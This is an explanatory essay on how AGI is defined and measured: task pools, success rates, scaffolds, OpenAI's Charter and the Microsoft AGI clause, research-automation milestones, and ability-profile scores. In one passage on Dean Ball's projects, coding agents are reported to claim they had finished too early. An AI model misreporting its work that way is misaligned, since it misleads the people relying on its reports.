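# What "AGI" means in practice: definitions by task length, and the claim that long work is many short tasks organised together

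## What a working definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can match or outdo people across most or all mental work, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several rivals are trying to build it, and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model (a trained network that takes in text or images and produces text). Soon afterwards the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Two weeks after the release, Musser, who had the same test scores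 to look at as the two executives, observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "AGI" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could start an arms race too fast for anyone to control. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an aircraft or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious. This definition is already based on replacing humans in a rough pool of tasks, but it doesn't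 specify how well a system must do them, so it gives no way to check a particular machine.

Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on ambitious approaches to AI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls emailing friends for ideas and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. The working title had been "Real AI", which Goertzel dropped because, as he told an interviewer in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. "Strong AI" was also a problem, because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd label for Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. Few people had noticed Gubrud's earlier use of "AGI", which came to light only some years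 later.

In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the term "AGI" as a reaction by researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else's research. In both accounts, the term distinguished one kind of research from another, which didn't require a test for when AGI had been achieved. Goertzel and Pennachin's explanation of the term, which Jasmine Sun quotes in *agi (disambiguation)*, opens with "loosely speaking" and requires a "reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve a variety of problems, including ones unknown when the system was built. They didn't specify how much is reasonable or how wide the variety must be. Goertzel also conceded that no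 real intelligence is totally general.

### Six choices

Anyone who uses the label "AGI" as a measurement needs an operational definition, which specifies what test or observation would settle whether a system qualifies. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sorts the existing definitions into four families and finds none of them operationally satisfactory on its own.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a formal account of what goes missing. In Majumdar's notation, "A is an AGI" is an unfinished sentence. The finished version is AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ says how often each task comes up, Π scores the system's performance, and B is a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tool use. Without those entries the claim is undefined, which is worse than false, because no evidence can count against it. Most everyday definitions also compare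 the machine with people, and most AI products are more than a bare model. In plain words, then, a usable definition has to fix:

1. the pool of tasks;
2. the people who serve as the comparison;
3. the success rate;
4. how much help the system may have;
5. how much time and money it may use;
6. whether the thing on trial is one model or a whole system.

A working definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count. News articles often say "cognitive tasks", and Sun asks whether that covers doing taxes, writing a poem, negotiating a salary or falling in love. Physical work used to count. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep having trouble with objects, and AGI came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet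 connection. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) excludes physical tasks from AGI and puts them under a separate heading, "Replacement AI".

The result depends heavily on which tasks are in the pool. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office processes. Even with an agreed pool, the result depends on how often each task comes up. Majumdar proves that a system can lose its AGI status if the mix shifts slightly towards tasks that it fails. With a plain average, moving 1% of the weight changes the score by at most one point, so this mainly affects systems close to the pass mark. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that a party claiming AGI can engineer the verdict if it also chooses the tasks.

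"Better than a human" is vague in the same way. Aguilera Briones lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the entire human population as possible comparisons, and each sets a different bar. Majumdar thinks the comparison is hopeless as theory, since people differ in schooling, culture and tools, and fail at arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects it, arguing that human cognition isn't general. These are fair objections to "human-level" as a property of minds, but they matter less for a practical test, which can name some people and measure them on some tasks. Such a test usually produces a human baseline, the measured or estimated time that a skilled person needs for a task.

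A definition of AGI based on task length has to specify the required success rate, which most definitions omit, because changing it can greatly change the result. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, reports that the stretch of work Astra can handle alone shrinks about tenfold, from 12 hours to 70 minutes, when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%.

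An average can also hide how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose one system scores 80% on every task, and another scores 100% on four tasks out of five and zero on the fifth. Both average 80%. Majumdar therefore also defines a stricter score, the level a system reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. If that fraction is a tenth, the first system still scores 80% and the second scores zero. Which score matters depends partly on how easily a test, a proof checker, another model or a person can verify the work. People can discard the failures when checking is easy, but if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, a system that is right half the time may do more harm than good.

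Much of the current interest is in agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to pursue a goal. An agent might get many kinds of help, including a search engine, a page of detailed instructions, or a person who steps in whenever it goes wrong. Musser reports that Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. This is useful evidence about what an expert can do with Astra, but weak evidence about what Astra can do alone. Aguilera Briones has no objection to a definition that counts prompted performance or one that requires full autonomy. The problem is a definition that doesn't specify what help is allowed, because a judge then can't know whether the performance counts.

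A working definition has to limit time and money because a computer can make a thousand attempts overnight. A machine that uses a million dollars of computing to do a bookkeeper's afternoon of work would pass a test of whether it can do the work, but not of whether it could replace the bookkeeper. Some researchers want a tight budget for a different reason. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading, so it should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple questions.

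The last thing to specify is what is being tested. A model works within a context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. It can't use text outside the window unless other software puts it back. That software is part of the scaffold, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold can run one copy of a model or thousands. Orchestration means dividing a job among many model runs, passing results between them and combining the output. It relies on decomposition, which is splitting a task into sub-tasks that can be done without knowledge of the whole. A firm could pass a test by orchestration even if no single run of its model came close to passing.

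Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the set-up around a model can change its score. The test puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments, where it has to work out the goal without instructions. The organisers, ARC Prize, scored Astra at 62.7% with their standard scaffold and 99.9% with an adapter that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reads the lower figure as closer to the ability of the single model and the higher one as the score of an optimised whole system. That is reasonable, though the standard scaffold arguably handicaps the model, much as forgetting every plan between moves would handicap a chess player. Both scores are real, so anyone citing "Astra's score" needs to say which set-up they mean. The AGI Society raises a related issue about OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations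 of fluid flow. A stronger internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it, so credit for the combined work does not automatically belong to Astra.

### One invented system, several verdicts

An AI might be able to attempt most programming jobs that take a skilled person a day, but finish each one on half its attempts and have no memory of the previous week.

A lenient definition, limited to programming for simplicity, could use one-day jobs and compare the AI with employed programmers. It could require a 50% success rate with no help, allow each attempt to cost up to a programmer's daily wage, and test only the model itself. The AI meets this definition despite its lack of memory, because none of the jobs last long enough to need it.

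The same AI no longer meets the definition if the required success rate rises from 50% to 90% and the other five choices stay the same. It also fails if the rate stays at 50% but the pool of tasks changes from one-day jobs to looking after a company's billing software for three months, because it doesn't know why it changed the tax rules a week earlier.

If attempts succeed or fail independently, and good tests pick out a working version, then four attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Someone willing to evaluate the whole system, and to pay for four attempts, could call the first failure solved. Retries don't help if "half the time" means that the AI always succeeds on half the jobs and always fails on the rest. They also don't help with the memory problem. A scaffold that keeps notes might, if the notes capture what the work later turns out to need, but people who agree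 about everything else in the example can reasonably disagree about whether they will.

Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under definitions based on performance. It failed under definitions based on the spread of a system's abilities or how efficiently it learns, and the answer was unclear under economic definitions because there wasn't enough evidence that the systems replace workers. The systems were the same throughout, so the different results came from the definitions. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates how the definition can change the answer but doesn't settle whether the models of late 2026 are AGI.

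### Dates that differ when expectations don't

Suppose two forecasters both expect the invented AI above in 2027, a version that succeeds 90% of the time in 2029, and one that can look after the billing software for three months in 2033. The first uses the lenient definition and says AGI will arrive in 2027, while the second requires the three-month job and says 2033. Their dates are six years apart, but they expect the same events, so nothing that happens in the meantime can show either of them to be wrong. Conversely, two people who both say "2030" may expect very different worlds, so their agreement means little.

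The wording of a survey question can change the forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Some experts may have taken the second question to be about when employers would adopt the machines. The surveys predate this year's models and their dates have held up poorly, but the gap shows why a forecast should state the milestone as well as the year.

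No single setting of the six choices suits everybody. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to trigger safety measures should do so early, even if that means false alarms, while one that decides a contract or a regulation has to give a clear yes or no. A forecaster needs a milestone tied to something people can already measure, to track progress towards it.

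## AGI as the work a system can take over

Several definitions of AGI judge machines as employers judge workers, by the results of their work. An early one came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". This test would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Jasmine Sun quotes Nilsson's proposal in *agi (disambiguation)*.

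There is a good case for this approach, because people mostly care about AGI for its effects on jobs, science and economic growth, and those effects depend on the work machines do, whatever goes on inside them. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything a person can is more like an addition to the labour force. Electricity, computers and the internet kept growth at about 2% a year, and Todd thinks an AI with such broad abilities could raise that rate.

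Work also produces evidence outside the laboratory. A developer can tune a model to a published test, but it's much harder to tune it to thousands of customers who want slightly different things and lose money when it fails. Jobs also test abilities that nobody thought to list. For example, an assistant who forgets what a client asked for last week will lose the client, and the employer will notice without having set out to test memory.

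### What the Charter's wording leaves open

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires deciding what most of its terms mean.

"Highly autonomous" rules out tools that only work in a person's hands, but it doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed. Human employees get instructions and ask questions, so a ban on all help would disqualify people too. An evaluator could instead count how often a person steps in to correct or redirect an agent during a task. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of its agents' successful runs on four-to-eight-hour research tasks needed at least one such intervention. The Charter gives no way to tell whether that is autonomous enough. *The OpenAI Mission*, an early post by company founders Brockman and Sutskever, used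 the phrase "automated systems" instead, which is a weaker requirement because a system can be automated and still need people to run it, as a car factory does.

"Outperform" could refer to quality or to value for money. Todd takes the definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a human for almost any job. But an employer might prefer an AI translator that does slightly worse work than a person if it costs a hundredth as much.

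"Most" could mean anything from just over half to Todd's "almost any", and its meaning also depends on what the judge is counting. If a clinic has nine clerks who earn £30,000 each and one surgeon who earns £400,000, an AI that can do the clerks' jobs can replace 90% of the staff, but those clerks receive only 40% of the pay. If the judge counts tasks instead of jobs, an AI might do four-fifths of the tasks in every job and still be unable to hold any of the jobs. Sun similarly argues that most jobs are more than bundles of tasks because they require people to take initiative, build relationships and adapt to change.

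Deciding which work is "economically valuable" requires a set of prices. An hour of accounting costs far more in Zurich than in Nairobi, so market prices give extra weight to whatever rich customers buy. They also leave out unpaid work, such as looking after your own child, even though a nursery charges for the same care. OpenAI's wording does not exempt physical work, so read strictly, it requires robots that can lay bricks and lift patients.

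OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work. A cheap, reliable system could conceivably take over most paid work without being generally smarter than humans.

### The remote worker and the $100 billion clause

Imagining the AI as a new hire makes the idea more concrete. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a "drop-in remote worker", which Todd explains as an AI that you can hire for almost any remote job, including scientific research. This definition excludes physical work. It also limits the help the AI gets to roughly what a new colleague would get, such as a login, some documents and a manager. Todd's own version adds that the AI must cost no more than a skilled human, and it excludes tasks that people value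 because a human does them.

A drop-in worker might arrive too late to serve as a warning, because employers can reorganise work around machines. Farm machinery took over most farm labour, yet nobody built a machine that could do every chore a farmhand did. Companies might likewise redesign office jobs around AI, one process at a time, and hand over most remote work before any single system could fill an ordinary vacancy.

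OpenAI and Microsoft needed a definition of AGI that they could use in a contract, because for years their partnership included a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

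A profit figure is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how much work a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from a modest assistant with a billion subscribers, or very little from a system that does every job, because rivals sell the same thing at cost. The wording also required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast them.

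In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on the panel's decision, as they ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI. The published terms included no criteria for that decision.

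The clause now appears to be no longer in force. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged, but on 27 April the companies announced new terms. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", with a cap on the total. Willison and The Verge both read that phrase as the end of the clause. The new terms rely on dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to agree on than whether AGI has been reached.

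### Taking over AI research

Other milestones cover only the work of building AI. One reason to focus on this work is that AI that does AI research could speed up its own improvement. It might therefore arrive before AI that can do most other jobs, and then help to build that broader AI.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defines the intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

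The behaviour of people at OpenAI provides some evidence for the first claim. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. In July, The Information asked the senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown about progress towards the intern. He said that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human intern. This is a small hiring test, but Brown works for the company that sells the model.

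The milestone is also much easier to meet than the Charter's definition. It allows human direction, while the Charter asks for high autonomy, and the term "well-defined" excludes many of the hardest parts of research. These include judgment tasks, such as choosing a research direction, whose results nobody can check quickly and automatically. OpenAI reports that people still set its priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. The small share of planning is weak evidence by itself, because a good plan can be short. Such a system also differs from a human intern, whom a laboratory takes on partly in the hope that he or she will become a researcher.

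The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. Its Automated Coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Todd lists the later ones:

- a Superhuman AI Researcher can fully automate AI research and development;
- a Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher;
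- a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks;
- an Artificial Superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The layoff test is clever because it rests on a choice that a manager could actually make, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a company's software output would fall by 60% without AI and by 40% without its engineers. The company would rather lose the engineers, so its AI counts as an Automated Coder, even though the engineers still matter a great deal. Todd's summary of the same milestone, an AI that can "fully automate" the coding work, describes a later point, and the difference matters when reading forecasts. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029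 to mid-2028. By November, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4.5

RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) describes how some technology commentators on X came to agree in the last days of 2025 that AGI was here. Anthropic had updated Claude Code, a tool in which its models write and run programs on a user's computer, and it had become far more reliable at complex tasks. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked in the White House earlier that year, said that Claude Opus 4.5 more or less counted as AGI, at least by the definition OpenAI uses.

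Ball set out the evidence in *Among the Agents*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional on 8 January 2026. In a month he had used coding agents to automate his invoices, collect and analyse state bills on AI, build a model that predicts American corn yields, and replicate three machine-learning papers. Few people could do all of that alone. He wrote in the post that the agents meet "some definitions" of AGI, a milder claim than the one on X, and called them "infant AGI". Ball answered the objection that the world looked much the same by saying that AGI is closer to the beginning of the story than the end, because people still have to put it to use.

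Ajeya Cotra had disagreed three days earlier in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), published in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI models can do. She argued that Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do several useful kinds of mental work, such as running a vending machine at a profit, and she didn't think a better scaffold or prompt would fix this. Agents could beat human experts on one-off tasks, but they lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, so they did worse on long, open-ended projects.

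The vending machine example alone proves little, since "most" allows for exceptions. The missing abilities are a better argument, because nearly every job needs them. Todd made the same case a little later about newer models. He thought nearly anyone could manage a job lasting several days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, better than those models could. Some people replied that the models had the raw intelligence and lacked only the scaffold. Todd answered that AGI hasn't been built until someone builds the right scaffold.

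Ball's projects show that the agents had broad abilities, but he chose the projects, directed the work and judged the results. He also found that the agents tended to say they had finished too early, so he made them write plans and ways of checking each feature before they started. The agents therefore fell short of "highly autonomous", and on the Charter's wording Cotra had the stronger argument in January 2026. Models released since then may be different, although GPT-6 Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench suggests that they still fall short.

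Cotra tries to avoid the word "AGI" and proposed a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own power grid, mine quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers and make those into chips. Cotra thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thought it might never happen.

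In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra added three thresholds that apply to any sector, based on how much output would fall if all the people left:

| Threshold | What happens when people leave |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls by less than 100%, so machines can make some progress alone |
| Parity | Output falls by less than it would if the AIs left instead |
| Supremacy | Output rises, because people were getting in the way |

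Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall to zero without people, because the machines would sit idle. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds nothing to a good chess program. For AI research, Cotra expected adequacy within a couple of years and wouldn't have been shocked to learn it had already happened. She expected parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

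These thresholds improve on the Charter by replacing "highly autonomous" and "most" with a quantity. A company is unlikely to measure that quantity directly, because it would have to stop all its researchers from working. Cotra concedes that it will be hard to notice when AIs first cross a threshold, because nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that are only just adequate. A company could at least take the human researchers off one project for a month and see how the AIs do.

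### When the work changes and employers are slow

Under all work-based definitions, whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which year's prices are used to value the work, because a task usually gets cheaper once a machine takes it over. Suppose an economy spends £60 on paperwork and £40 on nursing. Machines take over all the paperwork, its price falls by 95%, and people buy the same amounts as before. Machines now do 60% of the work by value at the old prices, but only about 7% at the new ones, because the paperwork is now worth £3 out of a total of £43.

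OpenAI expects something similar in its own laboratories, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up a growing share of researchers' effort and becoming the bottlenecks. People also invent new work, including supervising agents.

A defender of this definition can keep the target stable by freezing the list of jobs and wages at a chosen year, but an old list gradually stops reflecting the work people do. On a list from 1800, when most people farmed, today's farm machinery would do most of the work, and only the requirement of autonomy would stop it from counting as AGI. Another defender might welcome a list that changes with the economy, arguing that people really want to know when they will have no valuable work left to move to. That is a coherent milestone, but it comes much later than the phrase "most economically valuable work" suggests.

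Slow adoption also makes it hard to infer a system's abilities from its economic effects. GDPval is an OpenAI test made of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI blames the test, which it thinks doesn't fully reflect real work. Ball's explanation would be that people hadn't yet put the models to use. Either explanation would account for the muted effects, so those effects can't show which is right.

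One response is to include effects in the definition. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" means AI that can cause social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term can cover systems that are brilliant at science and poor at most other jobs, but as Todd notes, it doesn't help identify which systems would qualify.

Defenders of the Charter can reply that its test is whether AI outperforms people, and that a hospital's refusal to use a better diagnostic system doesn't make the system any worse. This is right, but the definition then loses part of its original appeal, because hiring and payroll figures can no longer show whether AI has met the test. Someone has to run trials that compare people and machines on the same job.

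Cotra's partial answer is to look where adoption is fastest. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because AI companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. Outside the AI industry, Ball expects delays that could last years, partly because firms that control valuable data or services may refuse to open them to agents. If both are right, AI companies' staffing decisions will be among the earliest real-world evidence of what the systems can do. But that evidence will be about programming and AI research, which are a minority of the world's paid work.

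## AGI as a single mind with broad abilities that keeps learning

Definitions of AGI based on jobs count only what a system can already do, and leave out what it could learn. Most people who have never kept accounts could learn to, and a firm that hires a school-leaver relies on this. Other definitions treat AGI as a property of a mind, regardless of the work it does. Under these definitions, making money is neither necessary nor sufficient for being AGI, and even a machine that took over half the economy could fail to qualify. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote with 32 co-authors, gives the example of the iPhone, which has made billions of dollars but isn't generally intelligent.

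This approach is appealing because it might predict how well a machine would do jobs that nobody has tried it on, including jobs that don't exist yet. A trial on tax returns only shows how well the machine does tax returns. But if people do their jobs by drawing on a few broad abilities, then measuring those abilities in a machine should give some indication of how well it would do other jobs.

### Ten abilities and a score out of 100

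Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which has shaped most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians use. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. Kevin McGrew, one of the co-authors, had earlier combined two versions of the theory into a list of 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and makes ten from the rest. Each is worth 10 points out of 100.

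| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
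| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to a rotated copy | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest number in a list quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

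Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. Most people would easily manage the tests of this ability, such as remembering the plot of a film from last weekend or laying out a balance sheet in the format that colleagues chose earlier in the week.

The total score can hide this weakness. If OpenAI had repaired every other fault in GPT-5, the model would have scored 90% and still been unable to remember anything from one day to the next. *A Definition of AGI* warns about this case and recommends publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also changes how the scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The coherence measure combines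 a range of averages that penalise low scores to different degrees, and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

Strict averages can also mislead, because they can exaggerate a small improvement. Suppose GPT-5 had earned one point out of ten for memory storage. The ordinary total would rise from 57% to 58%, but the geometric mean would jump from zero to about 49%, even though the model would still forget nearly everything. Any single number will mislead some readers, so the recommendation to look at all ten scores is a good one.

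Official scores for newer models don't seem to exist. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model* still used figures from the 2025 table. One likely reason is that people have to do the grading, because the definition is a list of tasks rather than an automatic test. OpenAI has released several better models since GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57% is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

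Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, has forecast when models will gain most of the missing points. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) sorted those points by how hard they would be to gain. It said that ordinary engineering would probably solve the problems with vision, hearing, speed and invented facts, but that memory storage needed a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note, he reported that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast. A model can't score above 95% without at least half the points for memory storage, so the forecast depends on that breakthrough. The blog post *Continual Learning* also starts from the zero score for memory storage, but argues that nobody can predict when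 AGI will arrive while this ability is missing.

Some psychologists reject the idea of measuring general intelligence. Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence doesn't exist, in people or machines, because different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for instance, learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. This objection is stronger against a single score than against a list of ten scores.

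Intelligence tests work on people partly because human abilities tend to go together, so a short test can indicate many abilities it doesn't measure. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination that hardly any educated adult has. As Melanie Mitchell said in the same article, a machine that gets a human's score on a test may not be able to do what that human can do.

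The ten headings also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when they received the puzzles as text, which suggests that weak visual processing had lowered their reasoning scores. Aguilera Briones adds that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but whoever applies it to a machine still chooses the weights, the conditions for testing memory and how to combine the scores.

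### From levels to profiles at DeepMind

In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance against generality. The performance levels run from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a Competent general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an Expert at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Generality has two columns, narrow and general. The Go program AlphaGo was a Virtuoso in the narrow column. ChatGPT counted as Emerging AGI because it could match or slightly beat an unskilled person at a wide range of mental tasks.

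The grid could describe a system that is broad but mediocre, which a yes-or-no definition can't do. But Scientific American noted that the proposal didn't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to measure performance against humans. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports a complaint that the grid has only two columns even though generality comes in degrees. It describes an alternative with five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

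DeepMind's next attempt, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), supplies some of the missing parts and lists ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give the same private tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of those adults the system beats.

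The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score, so a zero on one faculty stays visible however high the others are. A system below the human median on even one faculty has a significant weakness. One that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions from that.

So far this is only a plan for measuring, and the published profiles describe imaginary systems. When the paper came out in March 2026, good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition mostly didn't exist. The next day, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public DeepMind competition to build some.

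The two lists of ten look alike, but they differ in how they treat software around the model. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge it by what it accomplishes, regardless of how. They admit that this is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. It can also make a test measure the wrong ability. A system that looks up a historical date on the internet has shown that it can search, not that it can remember. As a partial remedy, they would give the human participants the same tools.

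### Chollet's test of how fast a system learns

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, has a more basic objection to testing what systems can already do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can raise with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Suppose two chess players reach the same standard, one after fifty games and the other after fifty million. They would do equally well in a tournament, but most people would call the first one more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

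The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third test, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, which also test exploration and planning. People can solve all of the games.

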